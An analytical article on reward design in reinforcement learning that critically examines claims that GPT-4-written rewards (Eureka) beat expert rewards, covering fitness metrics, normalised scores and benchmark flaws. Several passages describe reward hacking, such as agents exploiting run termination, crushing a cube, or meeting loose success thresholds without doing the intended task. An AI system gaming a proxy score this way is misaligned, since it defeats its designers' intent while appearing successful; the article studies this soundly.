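# Do rewards written by language models outperform rewards written by human experts?

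## Reward functions, fitness metrics and human intent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The formula that produces these numbers is called the reward function, and writing a good one is slow work even for specialists. Since 2023 researchers have been using large language models, which generate text and computer code, to write reward functions, and several groups report that robots trained with these rewards are better than those trained with expert-written ones. "Better" in these reports means a higher score on a test, which does not by itself show that the robots behave more as their owners want, and the reports are easy to misread on this point.

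### From a reward to a policy

At each step, the agent observes a state, such as the angles of a robot arm's joints and the position of the object in front of it. The agent then picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. Training starts with a nearly random policy and, if it succeeds, ends with one that collects a lot of reward.

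Q-learning, one of the simplest training methods, shows how a formula for reward becomes a policy. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates how much reward will follow if it takes that action there. After each step it corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in it. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later reward count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally tries a random one. The robot studies use neural networks and more elaborate updates, but they use the reward in much the same way.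 The update is the same wherever r came from and whatever anyone meant by it.

The most obvious reward is a sparse one, which is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. If r is zero at every step and the table starts near zero, the update rule keeps the table near zero, so the agent has no basis for choosing one action over another until it succeeds by accident. That happens soon enough in a small maze, but a robot arm moving at random will almost never pick up an object and hold it still. Designers therefore write dense rewards, which also give credit for progress, such as moving the hand closer to the object, touching it, or raising it a little.

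Dense rewards go against the advice in the field's standard textbook, in which Sutton and Barto write that a reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) quotes this advice but reports that 92% of the 24 practitioners surveyed had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. Designers can add rewards for progress in a way that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but improvised rewards usually change it.

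The same researchers gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience an hour each to train an agent in a small grid world. Food sits in one corner and water in another, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the best policy for the task. One gave a reward of 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. These values look reasonable as a ranking of how pleasant the four conditions are, but the agent adds rewards up over time, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants likewise chose rewards by judging each state on its own. Nearly all of them also wrote dense rewards, although every algorithm on offer could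 learn from the sparse one.

Most of the study's participants were students, and they had only an hour. People who build a public benchmark spend longer on the reward function they ship with it, called the reference reward, which is usually what represents the "human expert" in comparisons with language models. Still, the study suggests that an expert's reward function is typically the version that worked when its author stopped adjusting it, rather than a polished statement of what the author wanted.

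### The reward design problem

If a designer may reward an agent for things other than the goal, comparing reward functions requires a separate standard. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished the reward, which the agent learns from, from a fitness function, which is used to evaluate the agent's resulting behavior. They had evolution in mind. Animals find many things rewarding besides reproduction, presumably because animals that did so reproduced more.

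Their experiment used the original version of the food-and-water grid. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the agent was not hungry, and water did not directly affect it. They trained agents under 3,240 different reward functions, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared their total fitness. Rewarding agents only for not being hungry, the literal translation of fitness into reward, did very badly. The best reward function gave 1.0 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and −0.05 when it was both. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included an extra penalty for being thirsty while hungry, and fitness peaked when that penalty was 0.04. Reward functions that favored not being thirsty too strongly produced agents that were seldom thirsty but ate little.

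Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the idea out as an optimisation problem. In the notation that later work on robots adopted, it reads:

R* = argmax over R of E[ F(A(R)) ]

R is a candidate reward function. A is the learning procedure, including the algorithm, its settings and the environment, so A(R) is the policy produced by training on R. F is the fitness metric, which scores a trained policy. E is an average over the randomness in training and any variation in the environment. The problem is to find the R whose trained policy has the highest average score on F.

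By definition, the best reward function in the permitted set achieves at least as much expected fitness as any other in the set, including the one that uses fitness itself as the reward. If the human expert's formula is also in the set, a perfect search can't do worse than the expert. Whether a language model beats an expert on F therefore depends largely on which of them searches better, and a system that can write, train and score many candidates has an obvious advantage over a person who tries a handful.

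The A in the formula also matters, because a reward function is only good or bad for a particular learner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan while it looked for worms in a set of corridors. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to find the worm from anywhere, did no better with a specially designed reward than with the designer's own objective. Agents that planned less far ahead gained a lot from one. On this account, dense rewards compensate for a learner's limitations, and the right reward depends on what those limitations are. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the score of the resulting agents, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same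 order and 0 means no relation. An expert's reward that does worse than a competing reward under one training set-up might therefore do better under another.

The formula leaves out intent, meaning what the people who set the task want, including the priorities and limits that nobody wrote down. It takes F as given. This is not a problem in the grid world, where the experimenters defined fitness as time spent fed and so could not get it wrong. In a robotics benchmark, however, someone wrote the metric to represent a purpose, and it may not match that purpose. Booth and colleagues concede that specifying the true metric is itself a hard problem in many settings.

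Two papers state the reward design problem in nearly the same form but define the objective differently. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a program, F, that anyone can run on a policy, and calls it the ground truth. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a "true reward function" that represents what the designer really wants and that the robot never sees. In its example, an engineer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for keeping to dirt paths rather than grass. The robot does well in tests on ground that has only grass and dirt. When it later meets lava, which her formula doesn't sensibly account for, it may drive straight in. The paper concludes that a reward function is best treated as evidence about what its author wants, interpreted in light of the situations the author had in mind. *Consequentialist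 Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that the designer's true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so any agent in practice optimises a proxy.

In this sense, a computable F is also a stand-in. It is usually a better one than R because it doesn't also have to guide learning, but someone still wrote it with particular situations in mind, as Alice did.

### A cube, held for two seconds

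Take a robot arm that must pick up a cube and hold it at a marked height for two seconds. The task comes from the glossary of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-writing methods by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. The formulas and numbers below are invented for illustration. A plausible dense reward, paid ten times a second, would be:

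R = e^(−10d) + min(h/H, 1) + hold

The distance from the gripper to the cube, in metres, is d. The first term rises as the gripper approaches the cube, from 0.05 at 30 centimetres to 0.61 at 5 centimetres and 1 at contact, so the agent is rewarded for getting closer before it has lifted anything. The second term grows as the cube's height h approaches the target height H. The third is 1 when the cube is within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise.

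A fitness metric could be much simpler, such as the fraction of ten runs in which the trained policy keeps the cube within a centimetre of the target for two unbroken seconds. Eight successes would give F = 0.8.

R and F can rank policies differently because of a small detail, such as when a run ends. Suppose each run lasts up to ten seconds but stops as soon as the robot succeeds, which it does by holding the cube steady in the air for two seconds. One policy takes three seconds to reach and lift the cube, earning perhaps 30 points, then earns another 60 by holding it steady, for a total of about 90. A second policy lifts the cube just as fast but lets it sag for an instant every 1.9 seconds. It never succeeds, so the run lasts the full ten seconds and earns about 237 points. The second policy scores far higher on R, but its F is zero. This is the same mistake the drinking agent made. The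 designer sees the zero, lets the runs continue after success, and trains again. F is meant to catch errors of this kind, and it does so well.

Suppose the owner also wants the cube undamaged. Neither R nor F includes grip force, and a hard squeeze may well raise the score because it makes slips rarer. Say a human expert who has seen crushed parts before adds a force penalty to the reward and gets a gentle policy with F = 0.8. A language model writes a reward without the penalty and gets a policy that crushes the cube but scores F = 0.9. The language model's reward ranks higher even though the owner would prefer the expert's robot, because F doesn't measure the part of the owner's intent that the expert's penalty captured.

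A careful designer would fix F by making it fail any run in which the force exceeds some limit, but this kind of fix only covers requirements that somebody has thought to list. The glossary's example of a problem that F misses is a jerking arm. A human rater might give a run with a jerking arm 5 out of 5 for completing the task but only 2 for doing it in the way the rater expected.

### Two claims about a better reward

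The claim that a model-written reward outperforms an expert's can mean that it yields a higher F with the same learner and metric, or that it serves the intent better. Anyone with the code and enough computing power can check the first claim. Checking the second requires someone to judge the behaviour or its consequences by something other than F. When F covers nearly everything the owner cares about, evidence for the first claim is also strong evidence for the second. But the crushed cube shows that a reward can raise F while serving the intent worse. This pattern is familiar from the study of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by means its designers did not want.

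In a well-known result, Ma and colleagues report that Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes and revises reward code, outperformed expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Their stated goal is to find the reward function that maximises the fitness metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* says that rewards from such systems typically far surpass human-written ones, but adds that a higher benchmark score does not alone show better alignment with the intended objectives.

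The second claim tends to appear when others describe the work. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), has a table of what each method improves. Its entries for Eureka and a similar system, Text2Reward, include "alignment with humans" as well as success rate. This may be fair, because both systems have a variant in which people comment on the robot's behaviour and the model revises the reward accordingly. Ma and colleagues use the phrase "human-aligned" for this variant of Eureka. The 83% comes from a different experiment, in which F was the only measure of performance.

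## How Eureka was compared with expert rewards on 29 robot tasks

Eureka searches for a good reward function by having GPT-4 write many candidates for a task, training a simulated robot on each, and giving the one whose robot scores highest on F back to GPT-4 to improve. Ma and colleagues, who built Eureka at NVIDIA and three American universities, then compared the best function from the search with the one reward function that came with the benchmark for that task.

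### How the search works

The first prompt contains a short description of the task, taken from the benchmark's documentation where possible, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, which a script extracts. The prompt therefore shows GPT-4 which variables exist, such as the position of each fingertip, but not the expert's reward or the code for F. The rest of the prompt is the same for every task. It contains instructions to write a function in the simulator's format that returns each of its terms separately as well as the total, and tips such as passing a term through an exponential to limit its size.

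GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs from this prompt. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka uses each program that runs to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and computes F for that policy. It keeps the program whose policy has the highest F.

The surviving reward goes back to GPT-4 with a summary of its training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The summary lists the value of each term, and of F, at about ten points during training. In one round on the Humanoid task, where a two-legged robot must run as fast as possible, a term for upright posture had stayed between 3.0 and 3.3, while the speed term had climbed past 200. GPT-4 compressed both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and F rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The prompt includes advice on reading these summaries. A term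 that hardly changes gives the learner no useful signal, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If F stays near zero, GPT-4 should write a new reward.

GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates based on the survivor and its summary, without seeing anything from earlier rounds. After five rounds, Eureka keeps the best reward from any of them. Because the search can get stuck early refining a mediocre idea, the researchers ran it from scratch five times per task. That makes 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidates per task, minus any that crash, and up to 11,600 across all 29 tasks. This is practical only with a very fast simulator. The researchers used NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, which runs on graphics processors and can make training up to a thousand times faster.

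### Four hundred candidates against one

On each task, Eureka's reward was compared with a reference reward written by the researchers who had designed the task. The reference reward was used as it stood, whereas Eureka's was the best of up to 400 candidates. It had been selected for its score on F, the same measure then used to compare it with the reference reward.

The experiment compares a published formula with GPT-4 plus a great deal of computing. That is legitimate, since Ma and colleagues set out to find the reward that maximises F, but most of the advantage seems to come from the search. Averaged over each benchmark, the best rewards from Eureka's first round were worse than the experts', and only the later rounds produced better ones.

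One competing system, Language to Rewards (L2R), had a matched budget. In this earlier system, a language model fills in a template and picks from ready-made reward terms. L2R received 16 candidates in each of five runs, and Eureka was already ahead after one round, when both had used the same number. No human expert had a matched budget, so the experiment doesn't show how a person with 400 training runs per task would have done.

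The ratio of 400 to 1 counts only entries, not the several drafts the experts presumably wrote before publishing. The experts also benefited from each task's PPO settings, which Ma and colleagues note are tuned to make the human-written rewards work well. Every method used these settings unchanged, and a reward that works well with one set of training settings can do badly with another. Still, Eureka had five rounds to find rewards that suited the settings, so its search probably made up for much of this disadvantage.

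GPT-4's training data might also have included the tasks. The researchers think it probably contained little about them, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when the data ends. They acknowledge that many of the Isaac tasks were already common in reinforcement-learning research in other forms, so they also checked whether Eureka's rewards were disguised copies of the experts'.

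For the final test, the researchers trained five new policies on each Eureka reward and five on each expert reward. They saved ten versions of the policy at regular intervals during each run, took the best version's result as the run's score, and reported the average over the five runs. This is more reliable than the search, where each candidate reward got a single training run and could win by luck. Eureka still has an advantage, because its reported result is the best of five restarts, and the best of several noisy results tends to be higher than a single one.

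### The count behind the 83%

Nine of the 29 tasks come with Isaac Gym. They include balancing a pole, hovering a drone, running on two legs or four, and turning an object in a robot hand. The other 20 come from the Bidexterous Manipulation ("Dexterity") benchmark and use two simulated hands for jobs such as passing an object from one hand to the other, opening a bottle or stacking blocks. According to the abstract, Eureka "outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks", with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

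The results section makes a weaker claim, that Eureka "exceeds or performs on par" with the human level on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29 tasks, or 82.8%. No other number of tasks rounds to 83%, so the 83% figure must refer to these same 24 tasks, including any ties. "Outperforms" is too strong if even one of them is a tie.

It is hard to know how many ties there were, because the success rates for individual Dexterity tasks appear in a chart rather than a table, and the results section doesn't define "on par". A few ties seem likely. On two of the Isaac tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball, F is how long the robot lasts before it fails. Runs have a maximum length, so two good rewards can both get the top score. The safest reading is that Eureka's reward was about as good as the expert's or better on 24 tasks, and worse on five.

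This qualification is often left out. On their project page, Ma and colleagues again write that Eureka's rewards "outperform" the human ones on 83% of tasks, and call them "super human-level". *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a successor to Eureka, reports averages instead of the count of wins. On Dexterity, it gives a success rate of 55.3% for Eureka, 45.9% for the experts and 10.4% for training on F directly. A lead of nine percentage points over 20 difficult tasks is a good result, but most readers would expect a larger lead from the phrase "super human-level".

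### The human-normalised score

The Isaac tasks measure F in different units, such as running speed or the number of successful turns in a row. To put them on one scale, Ma and colleagues use the human-normalised score:

score = (method − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Each term on the right is a result on F. "Sparse" is the result when the agent trains on F itself, without a dense reward. As long as the expert's reward does better than sparse training, the expert scores 1 and sparse training scores 0 by definition. If sparse training reaches 2, the expert's reward 6 and the model's reward 8, the model scores (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, meaning its reward achieved one and a half times the expert's gain over sparse training.

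Now suppose that sparse training reaches 5.9, the expert's reward 6.0 and the model's 6.3. The model's robot is only 5% better than the expert's, but its score is 0.4/0.1 = 4. The score is high because the expert's reward gained only 0.1 over sparse training, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the model's lead. The two tasks average 2.75, and most of that comes from this task, where the three robots perform about equally well.

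Because the formula uses an absolute value, an expert's reward that does worse than sparse training scores −1, and a model's reward that beats it can still have a negative score. The measure can therefore understate a model's success as well as exaggerate it.

Eureka's results include a large outlier. On FrankaCabinet, where a robot arm has to pull open a drawer, one Eureka reward scores 11.98. If Eureka had tied with the expert on the other eight Isaac tasks, that score alone would raise the average to 2.2. To reduce the effect of such outliers, the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before computing the 52%. With that limit, the average in the same example would be 1.2.

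The limit is sensible, but it makes the average lopsided, because a single task can score up to 200% above the expert but no more than 100% below. If Eureka reached the limit on eight tasks and tied with the expert on the other 21, its average gain would be 55%. The published 52% could therefore come from a moderate lead on most tasks or a very large lead on about a quarter of them. Either way, it does not mean that the robots were 52% faster or succeeded 52% more often.

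A later rerun shows this happening task by task. *RF-Agent* (2026), which proposes a rival search method, tests Eureka on seven of the nine Isaac tasks with a newer model, GPT-4o, and 80 candidates per task. The last column below is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Task | Sparse | Expert | Eureka | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 0.85 |
| Anymal | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
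| Humanoid | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| Quadcopter | −1.35 | −0.08 | −0.03 | 1.04 |
| AllegroHand | 0.03 | 11.41 | 22.55 | 1.98 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| ShadowHand | 0.04 | 8.56 | 12.27 | 1.44 |

Eureka's average score is 2.00, or twice the expert's gain. Without FrankaCabinet, the drawer task, the average is about 1.2. Eureka does outperform the expert on that task. Its robot succeeds about half the time, compared with about one time in nine for the expert's. But Eureka's score there is calculated by dividing by the expert's gain of 0.07, and the expert's result varied by about that much between training runs. If the expert had averaged 0.18 instead of 0.11, Eureka's score on the task would have been 3.4.

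In this rerun, the expert's reward also outperforms Eureka's on Ant and Humanoid, two running tasks, whereas the original paper reports that Eureka matched or beat the expert on every Isaac task. I would not call this a failed replication, because the rerun used a fifth as many candidates and the gap on Humanoid is smaller than the spread between training runs.

 The people who run a rival's method as a baseline also have little reason to get the best out of it.

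### What the search and the model each contributed

Ma and colleagues removed parts of Eureka to measure how much each contributed. In one test, GPT-4 wrote 32 candidate rewards in a single batch, as many as two normal rounds produce, without revising them. On both benchmarks, the best of these did worse than Eureka's best reward after two rounds. Revising rewards therefore helped more than writing extra first attempts, at least at this small scale.

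In another test, GPT-4 saw only the values of F during training, not those of the separate terms. The average human-normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and it fell more on the more complex robots. The researchers conclude that the full summary lets GPT-4 make targeted edits.

The average supports *Eureka*'s claim, but one of the paper's examples is less convincing. On ShadowHand, where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 read the summary and added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty in the code is e^(−10(ω − 5)) when the speed ω exceeds 5, and zero otherwise. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold but below 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so an object spinning very fast is barely penalized. F nevertheless rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and in the *RF-Agent*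 rerun, scores on this task typically varied by about 1 between runs. The edit may have helped for some other reason or had no effect.

Eureka scored lower with the weaker GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, but still matched or exceeded the experts on most Isaac tasks. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with models of varying quality. A later paper, *RF-Agent*, reports that with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, Eureka averaged only 0.63 and fell behind the expert on four of the seven tasks. The smaller budget of 80 candidates may partly explain this.

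### How the rewards differ from the experts'

To find out whether GPT-4 was just rewriting familiar formulas, the researchers computed both Eureka's reward and the expert's for each step of a training run on Eureka's reward, then measured the correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 when the rewards rise and fall in proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert's, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. The researchers suggest that experts' rewards are further from the best possible on hard tasks, which leaves more room for a different reward to do better.

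A few of Eureka's rewards correlated negatively with the expert's and still scored much higher. On FrankaCabinet, for example, Eureka's reward scored 11.98 with a correlation of −0.30. Ma and colleagues see such cases as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition.

Another of the paper's examples, a ShadowHand reward with a score of 1.45 and a correlation of −0.26, looks more like a bug that survived selection than a new principle. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and each orientation has two such codes that differ only in sign. Multiplying the object's numbers by the target's, pair by pair, and adding the products gives 1 or −1 when the two orientations match, and 0 when they are half a turn apart. GPT-4's code treats this sum as a distance. Its rotation term is therefore 1.65 for a perfect match when the sum is −1, but only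 1.00 for a perfect match when the sum is 1, the same as for an object half a turn off. The highest value does go to a correct orientation, which is presumably why the reward works at all. But a correct formula would correlate poorly with GPT-4's because of the bug alone.

The low correlations make it unlikely that GPT-4 was copying the experts. They are weaker evidence that it understands reward design better than they do, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep mistakes that happen to score well.

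### Starting from the expert's reward

The researchers also gave Eureka the expert's reward in place of its own first-round output and let it continue from there. They tested this on several Dexterity tasks, some where the expert's reward had outperformed Eureka's and some where it hadn't. On all of them, the combination did better than either the expert's reward or ordinary Eureka.

In the task of pouring from a kettle into a bucket, for example, GPT-4 kept all the variables in the expert's reward but changed how much they counted. The expert's reward subtracts the distances between the hands and the two handles and, once the hands are close, adds at most 0.5 for bringing the spout to the bucket. GPT-4 raised that maximum to 5 and, at typical distances, cut the hand penalties to between a fifth and a third of their former size. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

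Ma and colleagues infer that human designers generally know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. The kettle result is consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that the benchmark's designers stopped adjusting the weights too early. Changing the relative size of two terms is routine tuning, and an expert who saw that the policy almost never succeeded and could easily train 16 more versions might well have found the same fix.

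If so, Eureka's advantage should be largest where the expert's reward is weak. *RF-Agent* also provides some evidence for this, in a rerun of Eureka on ten Dexterity tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates per task. Eureka did well where the expert's success rate was low, but on several tasks where it was high, including stacking blocks and removing a bottle cap, Eureka reached less than half of the expert's rate. Sorting tasks by the expert's score guarantees some pattern of this kind, but it is still notable that 512 attempts by a small model fell so far short of one good hand-written reward.

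### What has followed since 2023

Eureka's result is now three years old. It used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the Isaac Gym simulator, which is now obsolete. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) therefore uses NVIDIA's port of Eureka to a newer simulator, IsaacLab, and compares the rewards it generates with the reference rewards included in IsaacLab.

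Researchers now mostly treat Eureka as the baseline to improve on, and many of their changes concern what it keeps from earlier attempts. Eureka only improves the best reward from the latest round, while *RF-Agent* arranges all its candidates in a tree and can return to a promising earlier branch. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, argue that showing the model a mediocre best reward leads it to produce similar ones. Their system instead keeps a table of the variables that earlier rewards used and how well those rewards performed. They also point out that different people write the task description and the success test, and may want different things.

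The human baseline has changed much less. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) covers 35 tasks but keeps the human-normalised score and Eureka's training settings, and *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same score and the same two benchmarks. Newer systems that report a larger multiple of human performance on these tasks are usually still being compared with the original human-written reference rewards.

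*RDA* (2026) uses Eureka with GPT-5 as a baseline and gives the model the task's success condition, which the 2023 version left out of the prompt. The paper's new method uses images of the robot's behaviour to work out where an attempt went wrong. Eureka's summaries contain only numbers, so GPT-4 could not detect when a robot scored well but moved strangely.

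## What Eureka's fitness metrics measure

F both guides Eureka's search and scores the result, so both depend heavily on what F measures. Ma and colleagues list all 29 formulas for F, which are short, in an appendix next to the task descriptions they gave GPT-4. The formulas fall into five groups.

| What F measures | Tasks | How it is computed |
|---|---|---|
| Time survived | Cartpole, BallBalance | Length of the run before the pole or ball falls |
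| Distance covered | Ant, Humanoid | Ground gained at each step |
| Tracking error, with a minus sign | Quadcopter, Anymal | Distance from a target point, or error in speed and turning rate |
| Successes in a row | AllegroHand, ShadowHand | Target orientations reached to within 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees |
| Threshold crossed | FrankaCabinet and all 20 Dexterity tasks | For example, 1 if the object is within 0.03 of its goal, otherwise 0 |

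None of the 29 formulas includes the force a robot applies, the energy it uses or how smoothly it moves.

### Where the formula fits the task

For a good number of tasks this hardly matters. The Cartpole description asks for a pole that stays upright on a cart, and the time before it falls measures just that. Anymal is a four-legged robot that must follow randomly chosen forward, sideways and turning speeds, and F adds up its errors in following them. In the catching tasks, an object that ends up within three centimetres of its goal in the other hand has almost certainly been caught. (The appendix gives no units, but lengths in this simulator are normally in metres.)

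Unlike human judgments, the metrics also apply equally to every reward, and anyone with the code can recompute them. The benchmarks' designers wrote them, so Ma and colleagues could not choose formulas that suited GPT-4. A search that trains thousands of robots also needs a score that a program can calculate, because it would be impractical for people to watch thousands of videos.

Even for Humanoid, the fitness metric F matches the task description. The description is "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and F is forward speed. If F is missing something, the description is missing it too.

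### Thresholds that stand in for a task

F matches the task description less closely on some of the Dexterity tasks. In the description of Kettle, two hands must pour water, simulated by small balls, from a kettle into a bucket. F is 1 if the kettle's spout is within five centimetres of the bucket. It doesn't depend on where the balls are or whether the kettle tilts, so holding a full kettle level with its spout at the bucket counts as a success.

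Eureka's most impressive repair raised the success rate on Kettle from 11% to 91%, but that rate measured only how often the spout reached the bucket. The expert's reward had no term for tilting or water either, so the comparison was fair, though it tested bringing a kettle to a bucket rather than pouring.

The metric for GraspAndPlace is even looser. The robot should pick up a block and put it in a bucket, but F counts any block within 20 centimetres of the bucket as a success. The formula doesn't require the hand to let go or the block to be inside. A block lying beside the bucket might pass, depending on the bucket's size and which point on it the program measures from. Most robots that score well may drop the block in, but the success rate can't distinguish them from robots that only bring it close.

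In PushBlock, two hands push two blocks to separate goals. The formula gives full marks when both blocks are within 10 centimetres of their goals, half marks when only the left one is, and nothing when only the right one is. The benchmark code that Ma and colleagues print for this task also updates the score only while it is zero. A robot that delivers the left block first therefore stays at 0.5, even if the right block arrives a moment later, while a robot that delivers the right block first and then the left gets 1. The order shouldn't matter, but a search that selects on F will favour rewards that happen to make the robot deliver the right block first.

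The four door tasks are harder to interpret, because their names, descriptions and formulas disagree.

| Task | What the description asks for | F is 1 when "door handle distance" is |
|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Below 0.5 |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Above 0.5 |
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Below 0.5 |

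The appendix doesn't define the distance. If it is the gap between the two handles of a double door, a small value means the door is closed. In that case, the first three formulas match the tasks' names but contradict their descriptions, while the fourth matches its description but contradicts its name.

This may just be careless copying. The appendix has other slips, such as a misplaced bracket in the formula for CatchAbreast and a description of CatchOver2Underarm that mentions two objects where the formula has only one. The printed list doesn't show whether the simulator's code contains the same mismatches. But if GPT-4 received these descriptions as printed, it was told to open doors in tasks where success meant closing them. Rewards that followed the descriptions would have scored near zero, though the search could still have reached a high score with rewards that didn't follow them.

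### What the expert's reward contains

Humanoid shows most clearly what an expert may include that F omits. *Eureka*'s expert reward for this task comes from NVIDIA, and the paper that introduced the simulator, *Isaac Gym* (2021), gives one formula for both Humanoid and Ant. The code is a better guide, since the paper prints the effort term without its minus sign. Rofunc, a robot-learning software library, includes a copy of NVIDIA's code for Humanoid. At each step, that code adds up:

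- progress towards a target 1,000 metres away, divided by the length of the step, which makes it roughly the robot's speed
- 2 points for not having fallen
- a bonus if the torso is within about 22 degrees of vertical
- a bonus for facing the target, which shrinks once the robot is more than about 37 degrees off course
- a cost for large motor commands
- a cost for energy, based on the commands multiplied by the speed of the joints
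- a cost for pushing any joint more than 98% of the way to its limit.

If the torso drops below a set height, a fixed penalty replaces the sum and the run ends. The fitness metric F includes only the first term of that sum.

A robot trained on this reward can score lower on F because it maximises the reward. In an invented example, one gait reaches 6 metres per second and loses 1 point a step for effort, while another reaches 7 metres per second and loses 3. Leaving out the bonuses for posture and heading, the expert's reward gives the first gait 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 points a step and the second 7 + 2 − 3 = 6. Training will therefore favour the first gait, although F will rank it lower.

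Penalties like these are common in hand-written rewards. The Farama Foundation documents a standard Ant reward for MuJoCo, another physics simulator, that subtracts one penalty for control and another for contact. Ignoring them does little harm in a simulation, where motors don't overheat and joints don't wear out. On a real robot, preventing such damage may be a large part of what the owner wants.

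Some of the extra terms, though, are there to help the robot learn, not to express what the expert wants it to do. The bonus for staying up rewards the robot for not falling before it has learned to run. In the *RF-Agent* rerun, the expert's extra terms nearly doubled the robot's speed compared with training on F alone. Some of them may still have slowed it. Setting the penalty terms to zero and retraining would show whether F rises, but Ma and colleagues don't report such a test. Not all experts reward more than F, either. The expert's code for PushBlock calculates a penalty on the robot's actions but never adds it to the reward.

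### How selection on F treats the extra terms

GPT-4 also writes penalties for effort and rewards for posture, sometimes without being asked. An expert can keep such a term because it seems right, even if it reduces speed somewhat, but Eureka's search keeps a term only if the reward that contains it scores highest on F.

GPT-4 described compressing the posture and speed terms in the Humanoid reward as balancing them, but the change left posture with almost no influence. The revised reward contains e^(v/5) for a speed of v metres per second and e^(h/10) for a torso height of h metres. Crouching from 1.3 metres to 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.045, which the robot can recover by speeding up from 4.0 to 4.1 metres per second. Since F doesn't measure posture, the search didn't penalize rewards for neglecting it.

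Orientation gets similar treatment in CatchUnderarm, where one hand throws an object to the other. F requires only that the object arrive within three centimetres of its goal position. The expert's reward also asks for the right orientation:

R = e^(−10d) × e^(−0.2θ)

Here d is the distance to the goal and θ is the object's rotation error in radians. Starting from this reward, GPT-4 wrote that it would make the rotation term more sensitive, but its code lowers the weight on θ from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the weight on d from 10 to 12.5. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%.

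The expert's reward asked for the right orientation, but the robot trained on it did not achieve this. Throughout training, θ stayed at about 2.2 radians, the average for objects turned completely at random. GPT-4's edit therefore dropped a goal that the expert's robot had not met, which suggests that the expert's reward did not lose simply because it asked for more. To tell whether a lower score on F came with a gain elsewhere, one has to look at what the expert's robot does as well as at the expert's formula.

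### Twenty viewers and two runners

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F "may not fully align with human intent", and they ran a small test of this on Humanoid. They wanted it to run naturally, which is hard to express as a formula, so they replaced the automatic training summary with a person's comments. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16.

The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump. After the person asked for running, the next robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck. A request for upright running produced a robot that hopped on one foot. GPT-4's next attempt dropped the penalty for a low torso, and the person asked for the penalty to be restored. The fifth and final reward gives the robot −1 for any step in which its torso is below one metre or it is turning too fast, in place of everything it would have earned, including the reward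 for speed.

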